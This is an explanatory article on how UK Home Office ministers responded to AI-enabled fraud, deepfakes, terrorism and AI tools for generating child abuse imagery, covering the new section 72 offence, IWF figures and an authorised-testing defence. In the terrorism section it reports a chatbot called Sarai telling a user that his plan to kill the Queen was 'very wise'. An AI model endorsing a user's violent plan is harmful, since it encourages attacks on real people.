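# UK Home Office Ministers on AI Misuse and AI-Generated Child Abuse Material

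## The Home Office, its ministers and their first warnings about AI, 2023 to July 2024

The Home Office is the British government department responsible for policing, counter-terrorism, crime and immigration. Since 2023 its ministers have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) helps fraudsters, terrorists, hostile states and people who sexually abuse children. In April 2026 Parliament passed new offences they had proposed against AI tools for making child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that covers computer-made material as well as photographs and video. The first warnings came from the Conservative government that left office in July 2024. At that time the criminal law already covered computer-made abuse images, but not the software that produced them.

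### The three posts

The Home Secretary runs the department, sits in the Cabinet and on the National Security Council, and oversees the Security Service (MI5), according to the government's page *Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Below the Home Secretary, the security minister deals with counter-terrorism, state threats, cyber crime and organised crime, and oversees the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates organised crime. The current list of duties in *Minister of State (Security Minister)* also includes online safety, and the minister now also works in the Cabinet Office. The safeguarding minister is one rank lower and is responsible for policy on child sexual abuse, violence against women and girls, and modern slavery, according to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State*.

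AI misuse doesn't fit this division very neatly. In 2023 the security minister was responsible for fraud, including phishing emails written by chatbots, but since July 2024 that responsibility has belonged to Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister in the House of Lords. AI-generated abuse images concern both the safeguarding minister, because they are child abuse, and the security minister, because the NCA investigates the people who trade them.

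A minister can put a bill before Parliament and, if it passes, can usually choose the date on which each section takes effect (its commencement). Ministers also fund the police and the NCA, and they can call companies to a meeting and press them for promises. They cannot change an Act without Parliament, tell a police officer whom to arrest, or decide whether a case goes to court. The Home Office also does not regulate websites. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, and the technology department is responsible for the Act. In September 2026 Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, complained to the Home Affairs Committee that 43 police forces of different sizes must each handle both neighbourhood crime and specialist investigations (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

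Each column of the table runs in order of time, starting with the government that Liz Truss formed in September 2022.

| Home Secretary | Security minister | Safeguarding minister |
|---|---|---|
| Suella Braverman, 6 Sept – 19 Oct 2022 | Tom Tugendhat, 6 Sept 2022 – 5 July 2024 | Mims Davies, 20 Sept – 27 Oct 2022 |
| Grant Shapps, 19 – 25 Oct 2022 | Dan Jarvis, 6 July 2024 – 11 June 2026 | Sarah Dines, 27 Oct 2022 – 13 Nov 2023 |
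| Suella Braverman, 25 Oct 2022 – 13 Nov 2023 | Angela Eagle, 12 June – 20 July 2026 | Laura Farris, 13 Nov 2023 – 5 July 2024 |
| James Cleverly, 13 Nov 2023 – 5 July 2024 | Dan Jarvis, since 21 July 2026 | Jess Phillips, 9 July 2024 – 12 May 2026 |
| Yvette Cooper, 5 July 2024 – 5 Sept 2025 | | Natalie Fleet, 12 May – 22 July 2026 |
| Shabana Mahmood, since 5 Sept 2025 | | Satvir Kaur, since 22 July 2026 |

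Ministers changed especially often in the summer of 2026. Jarvis left to become Defence Secretary, and the Prime Minister's Office named Eagle as his successor a day later (*Ministerial appointments*, 2026). When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, Eagle moved to the environment department and Jarvis returned. Fleet resigned days after Burnham had kept her in post, as Ripoli (2026) reported in *È troppo per me*. Her successor, Kaur, also holds an equalities post in the housing ministry. Kaur was still issuing Home Office announcements in December, including *Crackdown on ‘honour’-based abuse accelerated* (2026).

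### The law on computer-made images before 2025

Parliament dealt with computer-made abuse images long before generative AI could produce them. The Protection of Children Act 1978 made it a crime in England and Wales to take or distribute an indecent photograph of a child. In 1994 Parliament extended the Act to pseudo-photographs, which are images, made by computer graphics or in any other way, that appear to be photographs. A pseudo-photograph need not show a real child. If the main impression is that the person shown is under 18, a court treats the image as showing a child, even when some physical features are an adult's.

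Making or distributing such an image carries up to ten years in prison. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Bowden* (1999) that a person who knowingly downloads an indecent image makes one. Possession is a separate offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, with a maximum of five years.

Those offences do not cover cartoons, drawings and computer graphics that nobody would mistake for a photograph. For these, prosecutors use the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which made it a crime to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. Under this stricter test, the image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or depict one of a list of sexual acts. The maximum sentence is three years. An AI-generated picture could therefore be illegal under either regime, and which one applied depended mostly on how realistic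 it looked.

All of these offences require an image, which left a gap in the law on tools for making abuse images. The 1978 Act covers stored data that someone can convert into an indecent pseudo-photograph, which plainly includes an ordinary image file. That wording is much harder to apply to an AI model, which contains numerical settings learned from a great many pictures rather than any particular picture in coded form. Someone who supplied a tool for making abuse images could in principle have been charged with assisting a crime under the Serious Crime Act 2007, but prosecutors would have had to prove what the supplier intended or believed about its use. Someone who kept such a tool on a computer but had no images was not committing any image offence.

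The law on written instructions had a similar gap. Since 2015 it has been a crime to possess what ministers call a paedophile manual, meaning material that gives advice on sexually abusing children. The original definition covered advice on making indecent photographs of children but expressly excluded pseudo-photographs, so a guide to making abuse images with AI could fall outside it.

The 1978 Act also had no exception for AI companies that wanted to check whether their own models would produce abuse images, so a tester whose model produced one would have made an illegal image. Ministers did not bring forward offences aimed at the AI tools themselves until February 2025.

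### Tugendhat on cyber attacks, fraud and elections

Tom Tugendhat, the security minister, spoke about AI in April 2023 at CYBERUK, the annual conference of the government's National Cyber Security Centre, in Belfast. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier. Tugendhat's *Security Minister CYBERUK speech* was mostly about ordinary cyber crime. He cited a new survey in which 32% of businesses had suffered at least one breach in the previous year and 11% had been victims of at least one cybercrime, at a cost of around £15,000 each. Near the end, he named AI as one of three matters on which he wanted government and industry to move faster together.

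Tugendhat argued that AI would make cyber attacks cheaper and less complicated by automating the search for weaknesses in a target's systems. He had already told the audience that criminals were selling ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays) as a service to groups with no cyber skills of their own. On his view, AI would continue this existing trend. The mechanism is plausible, but he didn't point to an attack in which anyone had used AI in this way.

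He spoke more briefly about politics. He said that language models could imitate credible news sources and spread misleading stories at huge scale, and that deepfakes (convincing AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened) would improve and increase the danger to democracy.

Tugendhat did not think AI development should stop. A widely signed open letter had called the month before for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He said he could understand such calls, but that nobody can "write laws against maths" and that rival states such as Russia and China would carry on regardless. He wanted the effort to go instead into alignment, the problem of making sure that very capable AI systems act in line with human values and interests, and he wanted it solved before anyone built an artificial general intelligence. This was an unusually long-term view for a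 minister whose brief was terrorism and organised crime. On child abuse, he said only that AI could help spot grooming and uncover rings of offenders, and he did not mention abuse images made with AI.

By the autumn Tugendhat's subject was fraud. On the eve of the AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, he gave a speech titled *Fraud and AI* at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. The government published the speech on 31 October. He said fraud made up around 40% of all estimated crime in the United Kingdom and overlapped with organised crime, terrorism and hostile activity by foreign states.

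Tugendhat's central claim was that AI might let one person run sophisticated scams on a scale that had previously taken an organised gang. "A few lines of code can act like Miracle Gro on crime", he said, referring to a plant fertiliser. In the same sentence he put the global cost of fraud in the trillions, but that figure covered fraud of every kind and does not show how much AI added. His main example was FraudGPT, a chatbot sold on the dark web that, according to its sellers, could draft convincing phishing emails in the style of the victim's bank. The sellers' advertisement is not strong evidence of what the product could do, and Tugendhat was careful to report it as a claim.

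He also acknowledged that "thankfully, relatively few AI-powered scams have come to light so far", but added that the known ones showed the potential. He said that reported fraud had fallen by 13% over the previous year, which he credited partly to voluntary agreements with banks, telecoms companies and accountants. His warning in October 2023 was therefore a forecast, based on an account of how AI could help scammers and a few cases. That doesn't make it wrong, since warnings about a new technology have to be given before its effects appear in crime figures.

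On deepfakes, Tugendhat said he had been fooled by a picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, made with the image generator Midjourney. He also described a fake audio recording that circulated in Slovakia just before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, a prominent politician, appeared to discuss how to rig the vote. His party, Progressive Slovakia, finished second. Tugendhat said hundreds of thousands of people had heard the clip, and he asked how many votes it had changed but did not answer. Nobody knew, and the party's defeat does not show that the clip caused it. He used the episode to widen the idea of fraud to include any attempt to blur fact and fiction.

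He made no demands of industry, but asked how companies could build models that resist criminal use and how AI could help find and remove harmful content quickly, given that most fraud starts online. His last question, for governments, was how to balance growth and safety across borders. The firmer commitments in the speech came from the government, which was negotiating an Online Fraud Charter with technology companies and planned an international summit on fraud in London the following March.

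### The October 2023 statement on child abuse images

Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, meanwhile took up AI-generated abuse images, a form of AI misuse that Tugendhat's speeches left out. During her visit to Washington in September 2023, she and Alejandro Mayorkas, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, pledged to tackle such images together. Police Professional's *UK and US pledge to combat rise in AI-generated images* quotes her as saying that they incite paedophiles to commit more offences and get in the way of finding real victims. They hinder the search for victims because investigators lose time trying to identify children who do not exist. Her claim that the images lead to more offending needs evidence about offenders, which a count of images can't supply.

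The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and assesses child sexual abuse images online, had begun to receive public reports of AI-made material earlier in 2023. It asked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to make the subject a priority at the Bletchley Park summit. In October it published a study of one dark-web forum for sharing child sexual abuse material, where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. IWF staff set aside images that showed no children or were clearly lawful, which left 11,108. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing these against British law. They judged 2,562 to be criminal pseudo-photographs under the 1978 Act and another 416 to be prohibited images under the 2009 Act.

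Press reports shortened this. Mobile World Live, for instance, reported almost 3,000 abuse images out of just over 11,000 AI-generated images on the forum, which is about 27%. But the 11,000 were the images most likely to be criminal, and the share of all AI-generated images that users posted there that month was about 15%. It may be more telling that around 86% of the criminal images looked enough like photographs to fall under the tougher of the two Acts. The study was good evidence that offenders could already make realistic material and were making it in quantity. It gave little indication of how common such material was elsewhere, since the IWF had picked a forum where it expected to find it.

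The images also caused harm that did not depend on their number. The IWF's *AI must be a force for good* pointed out that some showed children who had appeared in real abuse material years before, so survivors of abuse became victims again.

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, the Home Office and the IWF hosted an event on the subject for technology companies, charities, police and foreign governments. In *Home Secretary's speech on tackling AI-generated child sex abuse material*, Braverman said AI could be a force for good and that it was vital to stay ahead of offenders. The *Joint Statement* (2023) from the event also covered both AI's benefits and its risks, and included a good deal about how AI could help industry and police detect abuse.

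Twenty-seven organisations signed at first, including TikTok, Snapchat, the governments of the United States and Australia, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. German and South Korean agencies signed too, according to Mobile World Live. The IWF's *UK Policy work* puts the eventual total at 33. Stability AI was probably the most significant signatory, because it could act before an image was made, while a social media company can only remove one afterwards.

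The signatories made a modest commitment to keep up "the dialogue and technical innovation" on the problem, so that the risks would "not become insurmountable". The statement was not legally binding, and such a general commitment would be difficult to break.

### Action before the July 2024 election

Braverman left office two weeks after the event, and James Cleverly replaced her. The promised measures on fraud followed on time. At the end of November 2023, companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TikTok signed the Online Fraud Charter, a set of voluntary commitments on blocking, reporting and removing scams. In March 2024 the government held its fraud summit in London. Both dealt with online fraud in general, and they probably did not result from Tugendhat's warning about AI, since the government had planned them before he gave it.

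The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and Cleverly called it a landmark in his *Home Secretary's foreword* to the IWF's report on that year. The Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including abuse images made with AI. However, ministers had been working on it since well before ChatGPT, and its duties on illegal content did not take effect until March 2025. It regulates companies that run online services, so it does not cover a person using an image-making tool on a home computer.

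Tugendhat already chaired the Defending Democracy Taskforce, which the government had set up in November 2022 to protect elections and politicians from interference. He could raise the problem of deepfakes there, but Parliament passed no law against election deepfakes before the general election in July 2024.

The Online Safety Act created one new offence that covers AI-made images. Since 31 January 2024 it has been a crime in England and Wales to share an intimate image of a person without their consent, including a computer-made image that appears to be a photograph of them. Ministers had announced the plan in November 2022, before any of these warnings, and the offence does not cover making such an image without sharing it. In April 2024 Laura Farris, the safeguarding minister, who also held a post in the Ministry of Justice, announced a plan to criminalise creating a sexually explicit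 deepfake of an adult without consent. The government meant to add this offence to the Criminal Justice Bill, already before Parliament, but Sunak called the election for 4 July and the bill fell when Parliament dissolved. The tools for making abuse images of children remained lawful to possess.

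## The offences against AI tools for making child abuse images, February 2025 to December 2026

The Labour government took office in July 2024 and moved to close the gap in the law on AI tools. On 2 February 2025 Yvette Cooper, the Home Secretary, and Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, announced two new AI offences for the coming Crime and Policing Bill. The first would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The second would make it a crime to possess a paedophile manual on using AI for abuse, with a maximum of three years. The same package included an offence of running websites for abusers and a power for border officers to inspect phones and computers.

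### The reasons ministers gave, and the claim to be first

Cooper said that AI had put child sexual abuse "on steroids", a remark that the IWF's *AI tools have put child sexual abuse ‘on steroids’, Home Secretary warns* (2025) repeated from The Standard, a London newspaper. She mainly argued that offenders' online activity often leads them to abuse children in person. Braverman had argued much the same in 2023, and Cooper's statement added no evidence about offenders. Today's Family Lawyer's *UK becomes first country to create new AI sexual abuse offences* reproduced the announcement's description of a more direct harm, in which offenders use fake images to blackmail children into further abuse, some of it streamed live.

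Ministers said the UK would be the first country to create the two AI offences. A day later the 5Rights Foundation (2025), which campaigns for children's rights online, wrote that the UK had "just become" the first country to introduce such laws, but the bill was not introduced to Parliament until 25 February.

The claim is plausible if it refers to an offence aimed at the AI tool itself. Many legal systems punish people who knowingly help others to commit a crime, so a supplier of such a tool might already have faced charges elsewhere. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to cover AI systems designed for child abuse crimes in a revised EU directive. The vote only set Parliament's position for negotiations with national governments, and member states have to write a directive into their own law before it binds anyone. The IWF was still urging the EU to act after the middle of 2026.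 But Britain was slow to finish what it had announced. Fifteen months passed before the bill became law, and the tool offence did not take effect immediately.

### "Not a victimless crime"

Deborah Denis, who runs the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, welcomed the February announcement. She said it was a common and dangerous misconception that AI-made images do no harm because no child was in front of a camera, and that this belief helps to ease the guilt of people who view or make the material. Phillips also rejected the belief in parliamentary answers between December 2025 and February 2026, saying that AI-generated child abuse material was "not a victimless crime".

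The Home Office gave its reasons for the offences in a factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Offenders often make images of real children, either children they know or victims of earlier abuse. They use AI images to groom and blackmail children. The department says the material also makes abuse seem normal, and that its growing volume may make real victims harder to identify.

These reasons aren't equally strong. A child whose face appears in an abuse image, or whom someone blackmails with one, is plainly a victim. The argument about normalising abuse depends on how viewers behave afterwards, and the factsheet contains no study of that. An image of an invented child may still depend on the abuse of real children, because offenders use images of past abuse to train their models, as Derek Ray-Hill, then interim head of the IWF, pointed out (2025). Without that link, it would be harder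 to identify a victim of such an image.

### The IWF's counts from 2024 to mid-2026

Ministers relied on the IWF for evidence that the problem was growing. Its analysts confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. In 193 of the 245, the imagery was realistic enough for the law to treat it like a photograph. In November 2025, ministers used a later comparison covering only January to October of each year, which showed 426 reports in 2025, up from 199 in 2024.

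Videos rose far more steeply. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% according to the Home Office factsheet. That percentage implies only 13 videos in 2024, so the 2025 total is more informative. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, Britain's most severe category, which includes penetrative sexual activity and sadism. The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, including images of children under two.

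These numbers are in different units. A report usually concerns a web page, which may hold one image or thousands, so 426 reports and more than 15,000 images and videos over two years can both be right. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of every kind in 2025, so those it identified as AI-generated were well under 1% of its caseload.

The counts are good evidence that analysts are finding more material, and that much of it is realistic and severe. They can't show how many people make it, how many children it depicts or how much exists in private. A rise may come partly from more searching or from one large find. As AI images get harder to tell from photographs, analysts may also undercount them by recording some as ordinary abuse images. The counts are therefore a poor measure of the total, but an upward trend is much less doubtful because reports, images and videos all rose.

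### What section 72 makes a crime

The Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and it received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's collection of documents on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Shabana Mahmood had by then replaced Cooper. Section 72 of the Act inserts the offence for England and Wales into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A.

It is an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ...", which the Act calls a CSA image-generator. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply one. This applies even if nobody has produced an image with the generator, and offering to supply it is an offence even if no one buys it.

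Ministers had talked about AI models "optimised" or "designed" to produce abuse images, but the offence in section 46A uses neither word and does not mention "artificial intelligence". It covers a "thing" made or adapted for producing such images, and a "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. This removes the difficulty of fitting AI models into the 1978 Act, because a model's numerical settings are electronic information. The offence also covers a website that produces images to order, and probably some files that are not models but help a model to make such images.

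The term "CSA image" covers both older categories: indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children under the 1978 Act, and prohibited images, such as obscene drawings, under the 2009 Act. A tool that produces only cartoons can therefore be a CSA image-generator in England and Wales. The term excludes images from a film with an official age classification.

The defences depend on what the accused did:

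| Conduct | What the accused must prove |
|---|---|
| Possession | Someone sent the generator without any request for it, and the accused did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
| Possession, supply or offering to supply | The accused did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that it was a CSA image-generator |
| Any of the conduct | It was for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world |
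| Any of the conduct | The accused belonged to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ and was carrying out its functions |
| Any of the conduct | The accused worked for Ofcom, or was assisting it, and acted for its online safety functions |

People who make or adapt an AI tool cannot plead ignorance as a defence. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the prosecution has to show that they made or adapted the tool for producing abuse images, which is difficult to do unknowingly.

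The maximum sentence is five years, the same as for possessing an indecent image and half the maximum for making one. An offender who receives at least 12 months also goes on the sex offenders register. Victims of trafficking have a defence to many crimes that their traffickers compelled them to commit, but Parliament excluded this offence.

### Companies, internet services and the other nations

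Companies as well as individuals can commit the offence, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) noted. A director or manager who consented to the crime or connived at it is also guilty. British courts can try a company incorporated in the UK for what it does abroad. The Act does not extend that rule to foreign companies, so those that operate entirely outside the UK are much harder to prosecute.

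Internet services get three exemptions. They are not liable for merely carrying a user's data, or for the temporary copies that networks make to speed up traffic. A service that stores a generator for a user is also protected if it did not know what the file was at upload and promptly removes or blocks access to it once it knows. Since the Act defines an internet service provider as anyone providing a service over the internet, a site where people share AI models could rely on this third exemption. The exemption gives such a site a strong reason to act on a warning, but little reason to search for generators itself. Any duty to search comes from the Online Safety Act.

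Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions of the offence, also with a five-year maximum. In Northern Ireland an offender goes on the register after a sentence of six months rather than 12. The Scottish definition of a CSA image covers only indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, so the Scottish offence does not cover a tool that generates obvious cartoons.

### How the offence applies to developers, users and testers

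Ministers had in mind models that someone has adapted to produce abuse images. According to the Home Office, offenders adapt off-the-shelf models, sometimes to depict a particular child, and sell them to other offenders at a significant profit. The IWF found one anonymous web page with links to models that produced likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Under section 46A, it is an offence to adapt such a model, offer it for sale or keep a purchased copy on a laptop.

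A user who gets an abuse image out of a general-purpose model, one built for many lawful uses, has made an illegal image and faces up to ten years in prison under the 1978 Act. The model does not become a CSA image-generator, because nobody made or adapted it for that use. The Home Office therefore states that the image-generator offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That is broadly right because the offence depends on the model's purpose, but developers as a group have no exemption. A company that deliberately adapted its own model to produce abuse images would also be guilty.

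On an ordinary reading, section 46A would not cover a developer that releases a model knowing that users can easily get abuse images from it, because knowing that a thing can be misused is not the same as making it for that use. No appeal court has ruled on the wording. The IWF saw the gap in February 2025, when it asked for regulators to oversee AI models before their release and for developers of closed models to build in protections from the start. It hoped a separate AI bill would include these measures, which section 72 does not contain.

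Safety testers already risked making an illegal image whenever they got past a model's safeguards. Under section 46A, a tester who studies a model that offenders have adapted also possesses a CSA image-generator. Testers could argue that they were preventing crime, but they would have to prove it in court after being charged, so a cautious company would probably not run the test.

### Authorised testing

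In November 2025 Phillips and Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, announced an amendment to the bill to deal with this. It allows the government to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF to test whether models can produce abuse images. The Home Office calls this the technology testing defence. According to the factsheet, the Secretary of State can let suitable bodies hold CSA image-generators for approved work, such as testing what a model can do in order to prevent later crimes. A researcher who tests without permission faces the same legal risks as before.

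The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but objected that testing would remain optional. It wanted the law to require developers to test. Kendall argued that letting trusted organisations examine models would make child safety part of their design rather than an afterthought.

Her reply is reasonable. No government could sensibly order companies to run a test that might send their staff to prison, so the legal risk had to be removed before any duty to test could be imposed. But this doesn't answer the charity's point, because the companies most likely to apply for permission are those that already take the problem seriously, and a developer that would rather not know what its model can produce can still choose not to test it.

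### Manuals, websites, borders and nudification tools

Section 75 extends the 2015 offence of possessing a paedophile manual to cover advice on creating pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. The maximum sentence remains three years. In March 2023, well before ministers acted, the IWF found one such guide that offenders were sharing widely on dark-web forums. Scotland, which the 2015 offence did not cover, gets its own offence, with a defence for people who have a legitimate reason to have the material.

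The most serious of these offences, in section 77, is running websites for abusers, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. It covers people who provide, maintain or moderate an internet service, or help others share content on it, intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. A company whose service abusers exploit without its knowledge lacks that intention. Prosecutors already charge many site administrators with image offences, but the Home Office wanted a charge that reflected their greater role in the harm. The offence applies whether or not anyone on the site uses AI.

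Border officers could already make a traveller hand over a phone but not unlock it. The Act lets them require the traveller to unlock it if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse material, and refusing without a reasonable cause is an offence. Officers then scan the device for files that match the Child Abuse Image Database, the police collection of known material, which takes about 15 seconds. In trials with travellers who consented, officers examined only 44 devices, and 70% yielded useful intelligence, about a third of it relevant to child protection. The scan detects only files that the police already have, so it will miss newly generated AI images.

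The ban on nudification tools, software that alters a picture of a clothed person to make them appear naked, was not in the February 2025 package, although the IWF had asked for one that day. According to the government's summary, the ban covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a tool. The summary does not list possession, whereas possessing a CSA image-generator is a crime, so the ban is mainly aimed at developers and sellers. Someone who uses a nudification tool on a picture of a child can still commit an image offence. In October 2026 the Home Office issued police guidance on the ban, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

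### Commencement and prosecutions

The tool offence, in section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, did not begin on 29 June 2026, two months after royal assent, although some law firms had expected it to. Section 255 lists the sections that started automatically on that date, and section 72 is not among them. The list does include section 83, which requires judges to treat grooming as an aggravating factor when they sentence child sex offenders, and this may have added to the confusion. Section 72 needs regulations from the Secretary of State to begin. The Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decide when their own versions begin.

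The government made a first set of commencement regulations for 29 June, and the Home Office told its partners in *Circular 004/2026* (2026) that "certain provisions" had come into force. A guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), listed the reforms on sexual offending among those still to come. In late August, legislation.gov.uk, the official database of British law, still marked sections 72 to 82 of the Act as "prospective". None of the offences above on generators, manuals or abuse websites had taken effect by then.

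The position since August is less certain. On 6 November the database's contents page for the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* showed one commencement that its editors had yet to enter, for section 242. The page gave no sign of a start date for section 72, though the editors could already have entered one. Either way, ministers did not bring the offence into force for at least four months after Parliament passed it.

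Nobody can be guilty under section 46A for something they did before it began, so a person in England who merely kept an adapted model on a computer in the summer of 2026 was not committing the new offence. Prosecutors could still act against people who used AI to make images, as they had before the Act. In October 2024 Bolton Crown Court jailed a man for 18 years after he used AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold. The sentence also covered other crimes, including encouraging people to rape children.

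## Security ministers on AI in fraud, terrorism and cyber attacks, July 2024 to June 2026

The section 72 offence covers only tools for making child abuse images. Similar offences already existed for fraud and hacking. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to make or supply articles for use in fraud, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 does the same for hacking tools, whether or not they contain AI. A chatbot sold for writing scam emails, like the one Tugendhat described in 2023, was probably already illegal to supply. Terrorism law had no such offence for AI models built to produce propaganda.

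Dan Jarvis, who became security minister in July 2024, treated AI mainly as an opportunity in his early speeches to the security industry. In *International Security Expo 2024*, he pointed to the investment that British AI attracts and praised a program that blacks out personal details in police case files. In *International Security Expo 2025*, he again spoke of AI only as a British strength and something for the government to fund. His warnings about AI were about fraud and cyber attacks far more than terrorism.

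### Fraud

In his *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025* in December 2025, Jarvis described a case that the Financial Times had uncovered the year before. Fraudsters made a deepfake of the chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm, and used it to draw an employee into an emergency video meeting. Everyone else on the call was an AI clone. The employee made 15 payments totalling $25 million to five bank accounts in Hong Kong.

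Tugendhat had conceded in 2023 that few AI scams had come to light, and the Arup case was the kind he had been expecting. It proves that scammers can use a deepfake to trick an employee into paying out a very large sum, but not how often this happens, and Jarvis gave no count. His other figures covered online crime in general, and two of them are hard to reconcile. He said that cyber crime would be the world's third-largest economy if it were a country, and that some experts expected online scams to cost $27 trillion a year by 2027. That is more than China's annual output, so scams alone would rank second.

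That day he promoted a scheme called Share and Defend, in which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives internet providers data on fraudulent websites and the providers block them. The scheme does not depend on detecting AI, so it works equally well whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message that led the victim to the site. BT and the NCSC had blocked access almost a billion times in less than a year. The number of frauds prevented is lower, since many people would have left the site without paying.

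The government published its main plan, the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), on 9 March 2026, with a foreword signed by Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, and Lord Hanson, the fraud minister. According to the strategy, criminals use large language models to write convincing phishing messages and send more of them. They also clone voices, and they use deepfakes to win victims' trust and get into customers' accounts. The department added that criminals are "likely" tailoring these tools to particular victims and types of fraud. Tugendhat's warning had been mostly a forecast, whereas the strategy describes AI fraud as already happening.

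The strategy's account of the threat does not estimate how much fraud involves AI. The Crime Survey for England and Wales recorded over 4 million frauds against individuals in the year to September 2025, or 45% of all the crime it measures, up from 31% in 2016. Bank and credit account fraud rose by 36% between the years ending September 2023 and September 2025. The Home Office wrote that the causes of unauthorised fraud, in which money leaves an account without the customer's approval, were "still unclear", and it planned a call for evidence. The spread of generative tools in the same two years therefore does not show that AI caused the rise. Unauthorised fraud accounted for £371.8 million of the £629.3 million that criminals stole in the first half of 2025.

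City of London Police, the national lead force on fraud, reported a 395% rise in AI-linked fraud, according to a headline on the AMLP Forum page *Home Office launches a refreshed fraud strategy for 2026-2029*. This figure does not show what share of fraud involves AI, because the rise could have started from a very small number. Better surveys might not reveal that share either, since victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote an email.

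Some of the strategy's measures are about AI. The Home Office is leading work with the technology department and the Alan Turing Institute on a framework for detecting deepfakes, and in January 2026 the government held a detection challenge with support from Microsoft. The department also planned to try out an AI tool that checks suspicious websites and helps investigators get them removed, and it is supporting AI tools for recovering criminals' profits. It did not set out a separate sum for the AI measures. The whole strategy has more than £250 million over three years, including £31 million for an Online Crime Centre, due to start work in April 2026, where police, intelligence agencies, banks and technology companies are to pool their data.

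The legal duties cover all kinds of fraud. Since March 2025 online platforms have had to deal with fraudulent posts by their users. Ministers expect a further duty, on paid-for scam adverts, to begin in 2027 for services that Ofcom designates, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Much of the automated trade in online advertising falls outside that duty, and the government said it would legislate before the next election if a voluntary partnership with the industry did not work. Under these duties, a platform will have to act against an advert featuring a cloned celebrity, but the strategy places no new duty on the company that made the cloning software.

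Most of the strategy's targets are deadlines, such as a scheme for tracing scam calls by early 2028. Its main text sets no numerical target for reducing fraud. It does show how small the risk to offenders is. Courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the year to September 2025, about one for every 1,100 offences in the survey. If AI lets each fraudster approach more victims, as ministers fear, the number of people sentenced per offence will probably fall.

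Hanson runs the work day to day. He chairs a new group of ministers and public bodies that checks whether each is doing its part, alongside an older taskforce that includes industry. In his written statement announcing the strategy, he said that criminals were "leveraging technology" but did not mention AI. Jarvis (2026) repeated the statement to the Commons in *Fraud Strategy 2026*.

### Terrorism

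The Conservative government's counter-terrorism strategy of July 2023 had listed two ways terrorists might use AI: to produce propaganda and instructions, and to plan and commit attacks. Jarvis added little to this in his main speeches. The most detailed official analysis came from Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews terrorism law independently of the government. In early 2024 he had called for new laws on chatbots that could radicalise their users, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. He was more hesitant by July 2025, when *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) included a long annex on generative AI that divided the possible harms into seven types.

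| Harm | What Hall had in mind | His view of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda productivity | Faster translation and artwork | Covers people who publish illegal propaganda, but rarely those who built the tool |
| Propaganda innovation | Racist games, deepfakes of dead attackers | The same; no reason to widen terrorism offences |
| Chatbot radicalisation | A chatbot that encourages a lonely user towards violence | The hardest problem, with little that prosecutors could use |
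| Attack facilitation | Help with planning | Adequate |
| Attack innovation | New methods of attack | Adequate |
| Moderation evasion | Altering material so that platforms' filters miss it | Applies only if the material is itself illegal, and rarely to the toolmaker |
| Social degradation | Disinformation that sets groups against each other | Outside terrorism law, and should stay there |

Hall knew of only one case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan with a user. In that case, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years for treason and other offences. He had told a chatbot called Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend, about his plan, and it replied that this was "very wise". But Chail was mentally ill, and by Hall's account he had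 decided to kill before he created Sarai.

The law easily covers attack planning. It is a crime to do anything in preparation for a terrorist act, or to possess information that is by its nature useful to a terrorist, which Hall thought could include a specially adapted AI model. Radicalisation by chatbot is harder to prosecute, because encouraging terrorism is an offence when one person publishes something to others, and nobody publishes anything in a private conversation with a chatbot. The user has therefore usually committed no crime, and neither has the person who built the chatbot, because the general law on assisting crime applies only when there is a crime to assist.

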